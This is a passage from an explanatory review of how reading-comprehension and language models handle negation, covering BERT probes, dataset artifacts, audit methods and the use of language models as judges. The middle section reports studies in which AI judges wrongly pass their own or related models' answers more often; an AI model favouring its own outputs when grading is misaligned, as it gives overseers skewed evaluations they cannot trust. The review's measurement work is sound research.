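| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 6.1 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 2.2 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 5.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 2.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 5.3 |

Sen and Saffari describe the drops as 2 to 5 points, but their own figures range from 2.1 to 6.1. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the filler word lowered F1 more (to 67.6) than negating the questions did (to 68.9). The small drop after negation is therefore no evidence that this model responded to the meaning of "not".

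These drops probably understate how many answers changed. If adding a filler word makes one correct answer wrong and one wrong answer correct, F1 stays about the same even though two answers changed. Counting changed answers directly avoids this problem.

The filler words can also change how a question is read. "Who really wrote *Hamlet*?" suggests that the usual answer is wrong, and a reader might reasonably name a rival candidate. It is better to try several words and look at the results for each. Zhou and colleagues used a similar control, putting "indeed" in the original prompt wherever the negated version has "not", so that both contain an extra word. A model that picks its words partly at random may also give different answers to the same question. Yoon and colleagues prevented this in the six open models they tested by always taking the most probable next token.

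### Using a language model as the judge

A person can easily tell whether two answers have the same meaning, but checking tens of thousands of pairs is tedious, so Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna. They prompted it separately for each of the three checks, and it replied "pass", "fail" or "uncertain". They excluded uncertain cases from the later checks.

Three of the paper's authors then marked 240 pairs. Their majority verdict matched the judge's on 97% of the original answers and on 100 of the 102 decisions about repetition (98%). For a task this simple, the judge appears to be about as good as a person.

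The judge's verdicts on answer type are much less certain. They matched the human majority in 33 of 39 cases (85%), but in all 33 both had passed the answer, so the sample contains no confirmed case of the judge catching an answer of the wrong type. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 for the three checks together, but these counts imply that it was zero or lower for answer type alone. The type check is also the one that requires the judge to understand the negated question. To detect a repetition, the judge only has to compare two short answers.

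If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people mark a sample of the same answers. Let a be the share of real repetitions that the judge recognises, and b the share of real changes that it recognises. Then

corrected repetition rate = (judged rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

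Suppose the 40% in the invented example came from a judge that recognised 48 of 50 repetitions and 49 of 50 changes in a hand-marked sample. The corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.98 − 1), which is still about 40%. The interval, calculated with the formula of Lee and colleagues, widens from 32–48% to about 31–50%, because the judge's error rates are estimated from a small sample. The correction can be much larger with a worse judge. If the judge recognised 90% of repetitions but only 70% of changes, a judged rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 17%.

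One hand-marked sample may not be enough to compare several models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on biology exam questions and found that they told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for another. Using the same correction for both models could then make the better one appear worse. Yoon and colleagues' human check covered answers from only one model, Gemma 3-12B, so it doesn't show whether the judge is just as accurate on the other seven. It may be, since comparing two short answers is easier than marking biology answers.

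GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the questions and also judged the other models' answers and its own, and a judge may favour its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that give pass-or-fail verdicts, using criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer if it was their own or came from a related model. On one of the two tests with verifiable criteria, 11 of 12 judges favoured themselves, but only two by a statistically significant margin.

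*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no such preference. The model that judged its own summaries came within 1.5 percentage points of the consensus of three other judges. But the experiment had only one self-judging model and could not have detected small effects, so it does not contradict the other study.

Self-preference probably had little effect on the repetition rates in the negation study. A judge has little opportunity to favour its own answers when deciding whether "Madrid" and "Madrid" are the same, and Luna's own answer change rate ranked in the middle of the tested models. Self-preference could affect the type check more, because the criterion is vaguer and the human check is less reassuring. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, majority votes by several judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A cheaper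 safeguard for question pairs is to have a program count identical answers as repetitions, which leaves only differently worded answers for people or for judges unrelated to the tested models.

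## Early tests on reading-comprehension models

In 2019 and 2020, three groups tested how BERT handles negation, and all three found that BERT mostly ignored it. Kassner and Schütze negated fill-in-the-blank statements, a second group wrote short passages about two people, and Sen and Saffari negated the questions in five whole datasets. The tests measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Sen and Saffari's percentages also probably understate how much BERT ignores negation.

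### Negated statements with a gap to fill

The first test used LAMA, a collection of statements, each with one missing word. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced it to measure how many facts a language model remembers from pre-training. Most of the facts come from databases, but 305 come from SQuAD. LAMA's creators picked questions that make sense without their passage and have a one-token answer, then rewrote each one by hand as a statement. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ...". The model is given the statement without the passage and ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap.

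In *Negated LAMA*, the first version of *Negated and Misprimed Probes*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation into these statements, as in "The theory of relativity was not developed by ...". They did the same with statements from LAMA's other sources, for a total of 51,329 negated statements. They then compared each model's predictions for the negated statements with those for the originals.

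The table shows results for the 305 SQuAD statements. The accuracy figures come from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, and the other figures come from Kassner and Schütze, who used the same code. Transformer-XL and ELMo are other language models of the period.

| Model | Original statements completed correctly | Same first choice after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL large | 3.9% | 46.9% |
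| ELMo | 1.6% | 62.0% |
| ELMo 5.5B | 4.3% | 53.1% |
| BERT-base | 14.1% | 42.9% |
| BERT-large | 17.4% | 41.9% |

BERT-large did best on both measures, but it still kept its first choice for 41.9% of the statements. In the example about relativity, it put "Einstein" first both with and without the negation, which only lowered the name's probability from about 74% to about 55%. Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT mostly had not learned what negation means and often relied on which words tend to occur together.

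BERT-large completed only 53 of the 305 originals correctly but kept its first choice for 128 after negation, so the 41.9% does not measure how often it repeated a correct answer. At least 75 of the 128 repeated words did not match the reference answer. From these figures alone, the model could have repeated anywhere from none to all of its 53 correct answers.

The changed predictions are also hard to interpret. For "Chloroplasts need ... to replicate", where the reference answer is "light", BERT-large's top prediction was "time". When the statement was negated, the top prediction became "enzymes", which had previously ranked second. This change does not suggest that BERT-large processed the negation correctly.

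After "did not die in", the models' first choices were words such as "battle", "office" and "prison", whereas the original statement usually produced a city. The change is sensible, but Kassner and Schütze point out that people write "he did not die in prison" and rarely write that somebody did not die in New York. A model could therefore choose a suitable word by following common phrases, without knowing where the person died.

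This study negated statements based on 305 SQuAD questions, although Sen and Saffari later described it as negating the questions themselves. The BERT models were not fine-tuned for question answering and were given no passage, so the test shows how BERT treats negation after pre-training alone. Fine-tuning on questions could have made BERT better or worse at handling negation.

Models still fail at completing negated sentences. The part of the October 2026 benchmark most similar to the earlier tests is RippleEdits, which also consists of sentences to complete. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on it. When sentences the models had completed correctly were negated, the models repeated their original answers in 47.5 to 86.5% of cases.

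### A training corpus with as many negative as positive sentences

Kassner and Schütze first suggested that BERT did badly because negated statements are much rarer than positive ones in its training text. In the final version of their paper, they tested this by pre-training BERT-base from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences and a vocabulary of 349 tokens. Each sentence stated whether an adjective applied to an invented subject, as in "x is good" and "x is not bad".

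The test checked whether BERT could work out sentences it had not seen. For example, if the training text included "x is good", BERT should have been able to complete "x is not ..." with "bad". It completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly, so it had memorised most of them. For the unseen sentences, the paper gives an accuracy of 20% in its results table but around 50% in its appendix. These figures are hard to reconcile, but neither is better than guessing, since half of the adjectives are correct in each case.

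Kassner and Schütze trained BERT to fill in missing words in sentences, and it did not learn the effect of "not", even though half of the sentences were negative. The rarity of negation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they then fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every unseen sentence correctly, so it can learn the effect of "not" when it is given labels showing which sentences are true.

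This is good evidence about the training method but weaker evidence about real text. Such short sentences lack the clues that people often provide, as in "He isn't tall, so he needed a ladder". Perfect scores on labelling sentences also don't guarantee that the model would improve at filling gaps, which is a different task.

### CheckList and its two-person passages

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed an idea from software engineering, where developers test a program on small cases with known correct results. In their method, CheckList, the tester picks an ability, such as handling negation, and writes a template with blanks. A program fills the blanks from lists of words, such as names and jobs, to produce many similar test items. The items are deliberately easy for anyone who has the ability.

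They tested a BERT-large model that had been through fine-tuning on SQuAD and had an F1 of 93.2. This was higher than the scores that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for people on either version of SQuAD (91.2 and 89.5). Two of the templates tested negation:

| Position of the negation | Example passage | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. | Who is not an actor? | Aaron | Mark | 100% |
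| Passage | Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is. | Who is a writer? | Rebecca | Aaron | 67.5% |

A model that picked one of the two names at random would fail about half the time, so chance doesn't explain failing every item with a negated question. We would expect that result from a model that reads "Who is not an actor?" as "Who is an actor?" The passage doesn't rule out that Aaron is an actor as well as an editor, but "Mark" would still be the wrong answer.

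The published results don't include the matching questions without "not", so they don't show how often the model gave the same answer to both versions. The model probably answered most of the questions without "not" correctly, but it also failed other very simple tests. It failed 49.4% of items like one that gave the passage "Stephanie is an Indian accountant" and asked for her job. It failed 100% of the items that required it to tell which of two people "he" or "she" meant. The passages were far shorter than SQuAD's, which average 120 words, and their unfamiliar style may have contributed to the failures.

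Somebody could easily fill this gap. Ribeiro and colleagues published the SQuAD test items and BERT's answers in the code repository for *CheckList* (2020), with instructions for testing other models. A tester would only need to remove "not" from the negated questions and run the model again.

The 67.5% for negated passages is less reliable because the model's answers depended on gender stereotypes. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same kind of passage with one man and one woman, as in "John is not a doctor, Mary is", and asked who the doctor was. They then swapped the sexes and repeated both tests with "secretary". These are the failure rates:

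| Job | When the woman has the job | When the man has the job |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

All four versions require the same understanding of "not". Someone who tested only male doctors would have concluded that the model handled negation almost perfectly. A different choice of names and jobs could therefore have produced a very different overall failure rate. Testers could largely solve this problem by repeating every item with the two people swapped and counting the model as successful only if it gets both versions right.

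Ribeiro and colleagues also tested models that decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. One pair was "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?" BERT-base wrongly treated 18.6% of such pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa-base treated none of them as duplicates.

Another test makes it doubtful that this result reflects an understanding of negation. A question about becoming "a positive person" means much the same as one about becoming "a person who is not negative", yet RoBERTa treated 88.6% of such pairs as different, and BERT 81.6%. RoBERTa may simply have learned to treat two questions as different when only one contains "not", a rule that gives the right result for the earlier pairs but not for these.

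A model can score well on a standard test set and still have these problems. A BERT-base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative was right on 91.5% of the test sentences containing a negation. But it failed 84.8% of CheckList's items in which a negation at the end reverses a negative opinion, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

### Five test sets with every question negated

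Sen and Saffari ran a much larger test on BERT-base models, with a separate model for each of five datasets. Three of these, SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and QuAC, were mentioned earlier. TriviaQA contains 95,000 questions and answers from trivia websites, which Sen and Saffari paired with Wikipedia articles. NewsQA contains 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about CNN articles after seeing only a headline and a summary. Sen and Saffari converted all five datasets to the SQuAD 2.0 format so that every model could respond "no answer".

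Sen and Saffari used a program to negate every test question. It either inserted "never" before the main verb or changed a common verb to its negative contraction, so "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". They kept the original answer key, so a lower F1 on the negated questions is better.

| Dataset | F1 on original questions | F1 on negated questions | Negated F1 divided by original F1 |
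|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 2.0 | 3% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 42.0 | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 68.9 | 94% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 16.1 | 48% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 52.3 | 87% |

Sen and Saffari reported that the SQuAD model kept its original answer less than 3% of the time when a question was negated, while the other four models kept theirs between 48% and 94% of the time. They concluded that those four largely ignored the negation. They didn't conclude that the SQuAD model understood negation, because it had learned from its training questions to associate negation words with "no answer".

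The program may sometimes have put the negation in the wrong clause, especially in TriviaQA, whose questions average 15 words and often have more than one verb. Sen and Saffari do not describe any check for this, so it is unclear how many questions it affected.

### Why the 48 to 94% is probably too low

The figures of 48 to 94% are ratios of average F1 scores, not counts of repeated answers, and the invented example with 200 pairs showed that such ratios can be too high. But a bigger problem probably makes these percentages too low. It shows in the SQuAD model's score of 2.0, which seems impossibly small if it covers the whole test set.

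Sen and Saffari tested models on SQuAD 2.0's development set, in which 5,945 of the 11,873 questions are unanswerable. On these questions, a model gets full marks for "no answer" and zero for anything else. Since the answer key stayed the same after negation, a model that responded "no answer" to every negated question would score about 50 out of 100. Sen and Saffari got almost the same score, 49.5, when they gave the SQuAD model no question at all.

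To score only 2.0 on the full test set, the model could respond "no answer" to at most about 240 (4%) of the 5,945 unanswerable questions after negation. Its F1 scores before negation, 75.6 on all questions and 78.5 on the answerable ones, imply that it responded "no answer" to about 73% of the unanswerable ones. Negation would therefore have to make the model far less likely to give that response. But the model had learned to associate negation words with "no answer", so negation should have made the response more likely.

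The simplest explanation is that the F1 scores for negated questions cover only the questions that were answerable before negation. "No answer" scores zero on those questions, so a model that nearly always responds that way would score close to 2.0. It would be easy to report the wrong F1 by mistake, because Sen and Saffari used SQuAD's standard scoring program, and the *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* calculates one F1 for all questions and separate ones for answerable and unanswerable questions.

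If this explanation is right, the ratios in the previous table compare scores on different sets of questions. A fair comparison would use each model's F1 on answerable original questions, which Sen and Saffari reported for another experiment in the same paper.

| Dataset | F1 on answerable original questions | F1 on negated questions | Recalculated ratio | Ratio in the previous table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
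| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 42.0 | 90% | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.9 | 98% | 94% |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.1 | 79% | 48% |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 52.3 | 93% | 87% |

The four models now look worse and more alike, with ratios of 79 to 98%. The QuAC ratio changes most because its model earned much of its original F1 of 33.3 by correctly responding "no answer". Those correct responses would count towards the original score but not the negated one, so the model would appear to have changed about half of its answers. The SQuAD ratio stays at about 3%.

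This is an inference from the published tables, and Sen and Saffari do not say that they left out any questions. Their scoring may also have changed between drafts. An earlier draft lists "no answer" as the expected response to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", but in the final version they say they kept the original answers. Only the models' individual answers or a rerun of the experiment could show which questions the scores cover.

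The recalculated ratios still do not measure how often a model repeats its answer. The QuAC figure is especially uncertain because QuAC's answers average 14 words, compared with 2 to 4 in the other datasets. Two different long answers can easily share a few words, which earns partial credit even though the model has changed its answer. Because the original F1 is only 20.3, a little accidental overlap would noticeably raise the ratio.

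Yoon and colleagues found repetition rates of 37 to 71% in 2026, lower than the 79 to 98% for older models. This doesn't prove that models have improved, because the older models were extractive, the newer ones are generative, and the questions were different. A direct comparison would require giving both generations of models the same question pairs and counting repeated answers the same way.

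## Word shortcuts learned from training questions

A model can answer most reading-comprehension questions correctly even if it ignores the word "not". It only has to find the part of the passage that shares words with the question and pick a phrase there of the right answer type. Adding a negation to the question changes neither the shared words nor the answer type, so a model that works this way repeats its answer, as four of Sen and Saffari's five models mostly did. Their SQuAD 2.0 model rarely did so, probably because it had learned to predict "no answer" when a question contains a negation word.

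### Matching words and answer types

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, illustrate the matching method with the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions two palaces and the church, each followed by its building dates in brackets. A model can find the answer in three steps:

1. The question begins with "When", so the answer must be a date. The passage offers three date ranges.
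2. The most distinctive words in the question are "St. Kazimierz Church". They occur once in the passage.
3. The nearest date range is 1688–1692, which is correct.

If we ask when building activity did *not* occur on the church, every step gives the same result. The question still begins with "When", the church's name is in the same place, and the nearest dates are still 1688–1692, which is now the wrong answer.

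Weissenborn and colleagues used this method to guide the design of a fairly simple system called FastQA, which marks every passage word that also occurs in the question. Adding that mark to a basic network raised its F1 on SQuAD from 58.2 to 71.8. They read samples of FastQA's answers and found that the matching method accounted for about 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. In one error, FastQA was asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno and gave the date of the record high, which was in the same passage. It had found a date near the words "temperature" and "Fresno" but missed the one word that distinguished the two records, much as a model might miss a "not".

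FastQA's design encourages word matching, so its results don't prove that BERT also matches words. BERT receives the question and passage without marks showing which words they share, and has to learn how to use the two texts.

### What BERT could answer with parts missing

Sen and Saffari looked for signs of word matching in their five BERT models. For each question, they calculated the share of its words that also occur in the passage. When this overlap was higher, more models answered answerable questions correctly, but fewer correctly responded "no answer" to unanswerable ones. We would expect both results if the models treat shared words as a sign that the answer is nearby. Negating a question hardly changes the overlap. If 8 of a question's 10 words occur in the passage, adding a "not" that doesn't occur there lowers the overlap from 80% to 73%.

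In separate tests, they also shuffled the sentences in each passage, gave the model only the first word of the question, or gave it no question. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that uses no trained question-answering model. It returns the first person named in the passage if the question starts with "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". The table shows the F1 scores.

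| Dataset | Full question and passage | Shuffled sentences | First word of question only | No question | First-entity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

Shuffling the sentences in a passage made little difference on SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, so models rarely needed to follow the passage from one sentence to the next. Performance fell more on TriviaQA and NewsQA, whose passages average over 700 words. But shuffling leaves each sentence intact, so a model that understood single sentences perfectly, including negations, would also do well on this test.

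The scores with only the first word are better evidence for matching by answer type. On Natural Questions, a model given only a first word such as "who" reached an F1 of 50.3, about two thirds of its score with the full question. Part of that score comes from correct "no answer" responses, which a model can give without seeing any question, so the gain over giving it no question is more informative. That gain was 17.6 points on Natural Questions and 12.9 on NewsQA, but only about 2 on QuAC and 1 on TriviaQA. On SQuAD 2.0 the score fell, mainly because the model did worse on the unanswerable questions. Natural Questions and NewsQA also had the highest recalculated ratios after negation, 98% and 93%. This fits the idea that models relying on answer types ignore negation, but four datasets are too few to establish a link.

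The first-entity rule's scores may be inflated too. A version that returned the first person named in the passage, whatever the question, scored 26.7 on SQuAD 2.0, which seems too high to come from correct names alone. Some of that score probably comes from unanswerable questions about passages that name nobody, where the rule returns nothing and is marked correct.

Other results show that models do need the question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested the QANet model on the first version of SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions to inflate the scores. Its F1 was 79.1 with the correct questions, 14.8 with questions assigned to passages at random, and 4.0 with passages made mostly of random words. They concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed. But these results don't rule out word matching, which also requires both the question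 and the passage. A model could use every word of the question except "not" and still score close to 79.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how the mix of training questions affects what a model learns in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* They made two versions of several thousand SQuAD items. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", the hard version of the passage includes the dates when Luther entered university and received his master's degree, so the model has to recognise that receiving a degree means graduating. The easy version leaves out the date he entered university, so any model that looks for a date will find the right one.

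They then varied the share of easy questions in training from 0 to 90%. BiDAF, a model older than BERT, scored 69 on hard test questions after training only on hard ones, and 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. BERT's scores on hard questions also fell. BERT learned easy questions faster, reaching an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for hard ones.

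These hard questions required recognising a paraphrase, so the experiment did not test negation directly. Still, the models got worse at hard questions even when 10% of the training questions were hard. Questions whose answer depends on a negation are probably much rarer than that in most datasets, so training puts even less pressure on a model to learn what "not" means.

### Why the SQuAD 2.0 model responded "no answer"

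To find out why the SQuAD 2.0 model behaved so differently after negation, Sen and Saffari counted how many training questions with "n't" or "never" were unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" were unanswerable. In the other four datasets, the shares ranged from 6% to 48%.

These shares should be compared with the share of unanswerable questions in the whole dataset. That share is 33% in the SQuAD 2.0 training set, so a question with "n't" was about two and a half times as likely as the average question to be unanswerable. In NewsQA, 9.5% of all questions are unanswerable, according to Rajpurkar and colleagues. The share was 14% for NewsQA questions with "n't" and 6% for those with "never", so negation barely indicated whether a question was unanswerable. Sen and Saffari do not report the overall shares for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and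 QuAC, so it is unclear whether TriviaQA's 48% for "never" is unusually high.

BERT could easily learn the link between negation words and unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, because it only has to raise the no-answer score when it sees a negation word, without working out what the question means. The result looks right on most negated questions, because the passage usually doesn't say, for example, who wasn't the Norse leader. But it is wrong when the passage does contain an answer. If a passage says that Anna signed a contract and Ben refused, a model with this shortcut would respond "no answer" to "Who didn't sign?" instead of "Ben".

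The pattern probably comes from how people wrote the questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention something from the paragraph and have a plausible wrong answer there. The workers had about seven minutes per paragraph, at $10.50 an hour, and could see the existing answerable questions for inspiration. Adding "never" or "n't" to one of those questions is a quick way to meet these requirements. The workers who wrote the answerable questions had no such reason to use negation.

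In the sample of 100 unanswerable questions, only 9 relied on negation, while 21 replaced a name, number or date with another and 20 used an antonym. This variety helps explain why, in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), a model that saw only the questions in SQuAD 2.0 could tell whether they were answerable just 63% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. With the passage, accuracy was almost 95%. On average, then, a question's wording alone is a weak clue to whether it is answerable. But a rare word can have almost no effect on average accuracy and still determine how a model responds whenever it appears. If 5% of questions contained a cue that was right 85% of the time, using it instead of guessing would add less than two points to overall accuracy.

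Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) found a related weakness when they put the negation in the passage, in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on SQuAD 2.0, then added a sentence to each test passage that nearly repeated the question but contained "not". For example, one question asks which choice is "typically left independent", and the added sentence states that the base64 choice is "typically left not independent". The original answer, "encoding", is still correct and in the passage. F1 on these answerable questions fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38 to 45% of the questions, the models switched from a correct answer to "no answer".

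Tran and colleagues suggest that the models look for the sentence most similar to the question and decide from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. This seems plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of "not" from the effect of copying almost the whole question. Added sentences that used antonyms and different names instead of "not" lowered F1 by only 23 to 27 points, but they also copied less of the question.

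### Negation words in inference and argument datasets

Researchers had already found the same kind of artifact in natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. To build SNLI, one of the main datasets, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that could not be true (contradiction). Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

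Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the sentence the worker had written. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI sentences, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. In MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the figures were 54% and 35%. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. But none of the top words was common. The most frequent of the five strongest in MultiNLI appeared in only 7.6% of contradictions, so negation can explain only part of the classifier's success.

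Workers probably used negation because it was the easiest way to contradict a sentence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a worker who turned "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". In the paper's data, every sentence with "nobody is" or "nobody has" was a contradiction.

Two other datasets support this explanation, because the pattern weakened when the sentences were written differently. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in sentences written by lay people, but only one of the three was a negation in sentences written by experts. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) combined questions about films with right and wrong answers to make its sentences, so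 nobody had to invent a contradiction. Negation words were no longer among the strongest signs that one sentence did not follow from the other.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that the word "not" was a clue to the correct answer in a test of reasoning. Each item gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as that people can choose not to use Google. The model must pick the statement that connects them, either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. BERT answered up to 77% of items correctly, three points below the score of people without training.

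Niven and Kao measured how useful a word is as a clue with two numbers. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in exactly one of the two statements. Productivity is the share of those items in which the statement with the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. A model that always chose the statement with "not", and guessed when that was impossible, would get

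0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.57,

or 57% of all items right. On the test items alone, productivity was only 52%, so this rule would hardly beat guessing. "Not" therefore cannot explain BERT's 77% by itself. Yet BERT got up to 71% right when it saw only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, so it must have used other clues in their wording as well.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct choice reversed. Every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong statements. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

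### How to audit a dataset

Someone who wants to train or test a model on a question-answering dataset can check for these problems in an afternoon or two:

1. **Count the negation cues.** Search the questions for "not", "n't", "never", "no", "nobody" and similar words, and count each one separately in the training and test sets. Sen and Saffari's published counts cover only "n't" and "never".
2. **Tabulate the answers by cue.** For each cue, count the answerable and unanswerable questions with and without it. In a dataset with yes-or-no answers or labels, count those instead.
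3. **Look for clues nobody thought of.** Rank all words by how strongly they go with each kind of answer, and train a simple classifier on the questions alone.
4. **Test the model on negated questions that have an answer in the passage.** If it responds "no answer" to many of them, but not to similar questions without a negation, it has probably learned the shortcut.

The following invented counts, for 10,000 training questions, roughly match the pattern in SQuAD 2.0:

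| Questions | Unanswerable | Answerable | Share unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "n't" | 170 | 30 | 85% |
| Without "n't" | 3,130 | 6,670 | 32% |

A common summary of such a table is the odds ratio, which is 1 when the cue makes no difference. Here it is (170 × 6,670) / (30 × 3,130), or about 12. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MultiNLI. When a tester checks hundreds of words, some will seem to predict the answer by chance. To guard against this, Ravuru and Srivastava look for patterns in one part of the data and keep only those that reappear in another.

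For the ranking in step 3, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

In the invented table, 1.7% of the questions contain "n't" and are unanswerable. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 2% × 33%, or 0.66%. The ratio of the actual to the expected percentage is about 2.6, and its logarithm is the PMI. Very rare words can get high values by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts before calculating PMI.

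Step 4 takes the most work because somebody has to decide which negated questions have an answer. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) had its annotators accept anything that isn't X as an answer to "What isn't X?", provided it was a sensible candidate from the paragraph. It is simpler to write short passages with a clear answer, like the two-person passages of Ribeiro and colleagues. Their BERT-large named the wrong person every time, but judging by its high F1, it was probably trained on the first version of SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions. A model that had learned the shortcut from SQuAD 2.0 should respond "no answer" instead, which would also be wrong.

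The tester can also ignore the no-answer score and look at the model's best span. When Tran and colleagues did this with their milder added sentences, F1 rose from 55–59 to 70–76, so the correct answer had often been the model's second choice. If a SQuAD 2.0 model's best span for a negated question is usually the original answer, then "no answer" masks the same insensitivity to negation seen in other models.

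Deleting the suspicious questions is a poor way to fix a dataset that fails an audit. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then appear mostly in the other two classes and become a clue for those.

### Whether the model uses the pattern

An audit can show that a clue exists in the data, but not that a model relies on it. The SQuAD 2.0 model might respond "no answer" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" because it has checked the passage and found nobody who fits. Sen and Saffari's test can't distinguish this from the shortcut, though the shortcut is much more likely. High overlap and correct answers also don't prove that word matching made the other four models ignore negation. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT handled "not" badly even before it was fine-tuned on questions, so fine-tuning may simply have failed to correct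 an existing weakness.

A stronger test removes the cue but keeps the correct answer the same. For example, "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" could become "What types of pharmacy functions have always stayed in-house?" The passage answers neither question, so the correct response to both is "no answer". If the model responds "no answer" to the first but "high risk preparations" to the second, it was relying on the word "never".

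Ravuru and Srivastava automated this kind of test for inference. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and identified ten patterns associated with particular labels. They then used one language model to rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and another to check the result. Removing the pattern made BERT less confident in the associated label for nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa for only six. RoBERTa did not rely on the contradiction patterns that BERT used, though both had learned from the same data. In a dataset of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns associated with the labels but no sign that the models used any of them. Nobody seems to have run this test on SQuAD 2.0 and its negated questions.

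For recent language models, the shortcuts probably come from pre-training rather than from question datasets. Zhou and colleagues traced the bias in the open models they studied to pre-training. When they switched off attention in the models' later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because they removed the suspected cause and measured the effect. But accuracy reached only 64 to 69% at the best setting for each model, so the shortcut they removed does not explain all the errors.

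Yoon and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of the shortcut account, in which the model behaves as if "not" were missing. When a model repeated its answer, the negation still changed its internal calculations in the same way as when it succeeded, only less strongly. Models were also more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it. In these models, the effect of negation is often too weak to outweigh a strong association, such as the one between Spain's capital and Madrid.

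## Tests with answer options, yes-or-no answers and edited passages

An open question containing "not" is hard to score because it can have too many correct answers. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the model two options, asking for a yes or a no, or negating the passage instead of the question. However, all three designs also let a model pass or fail for reasons unrelated to negation.

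### NeQA: negated questions with two options

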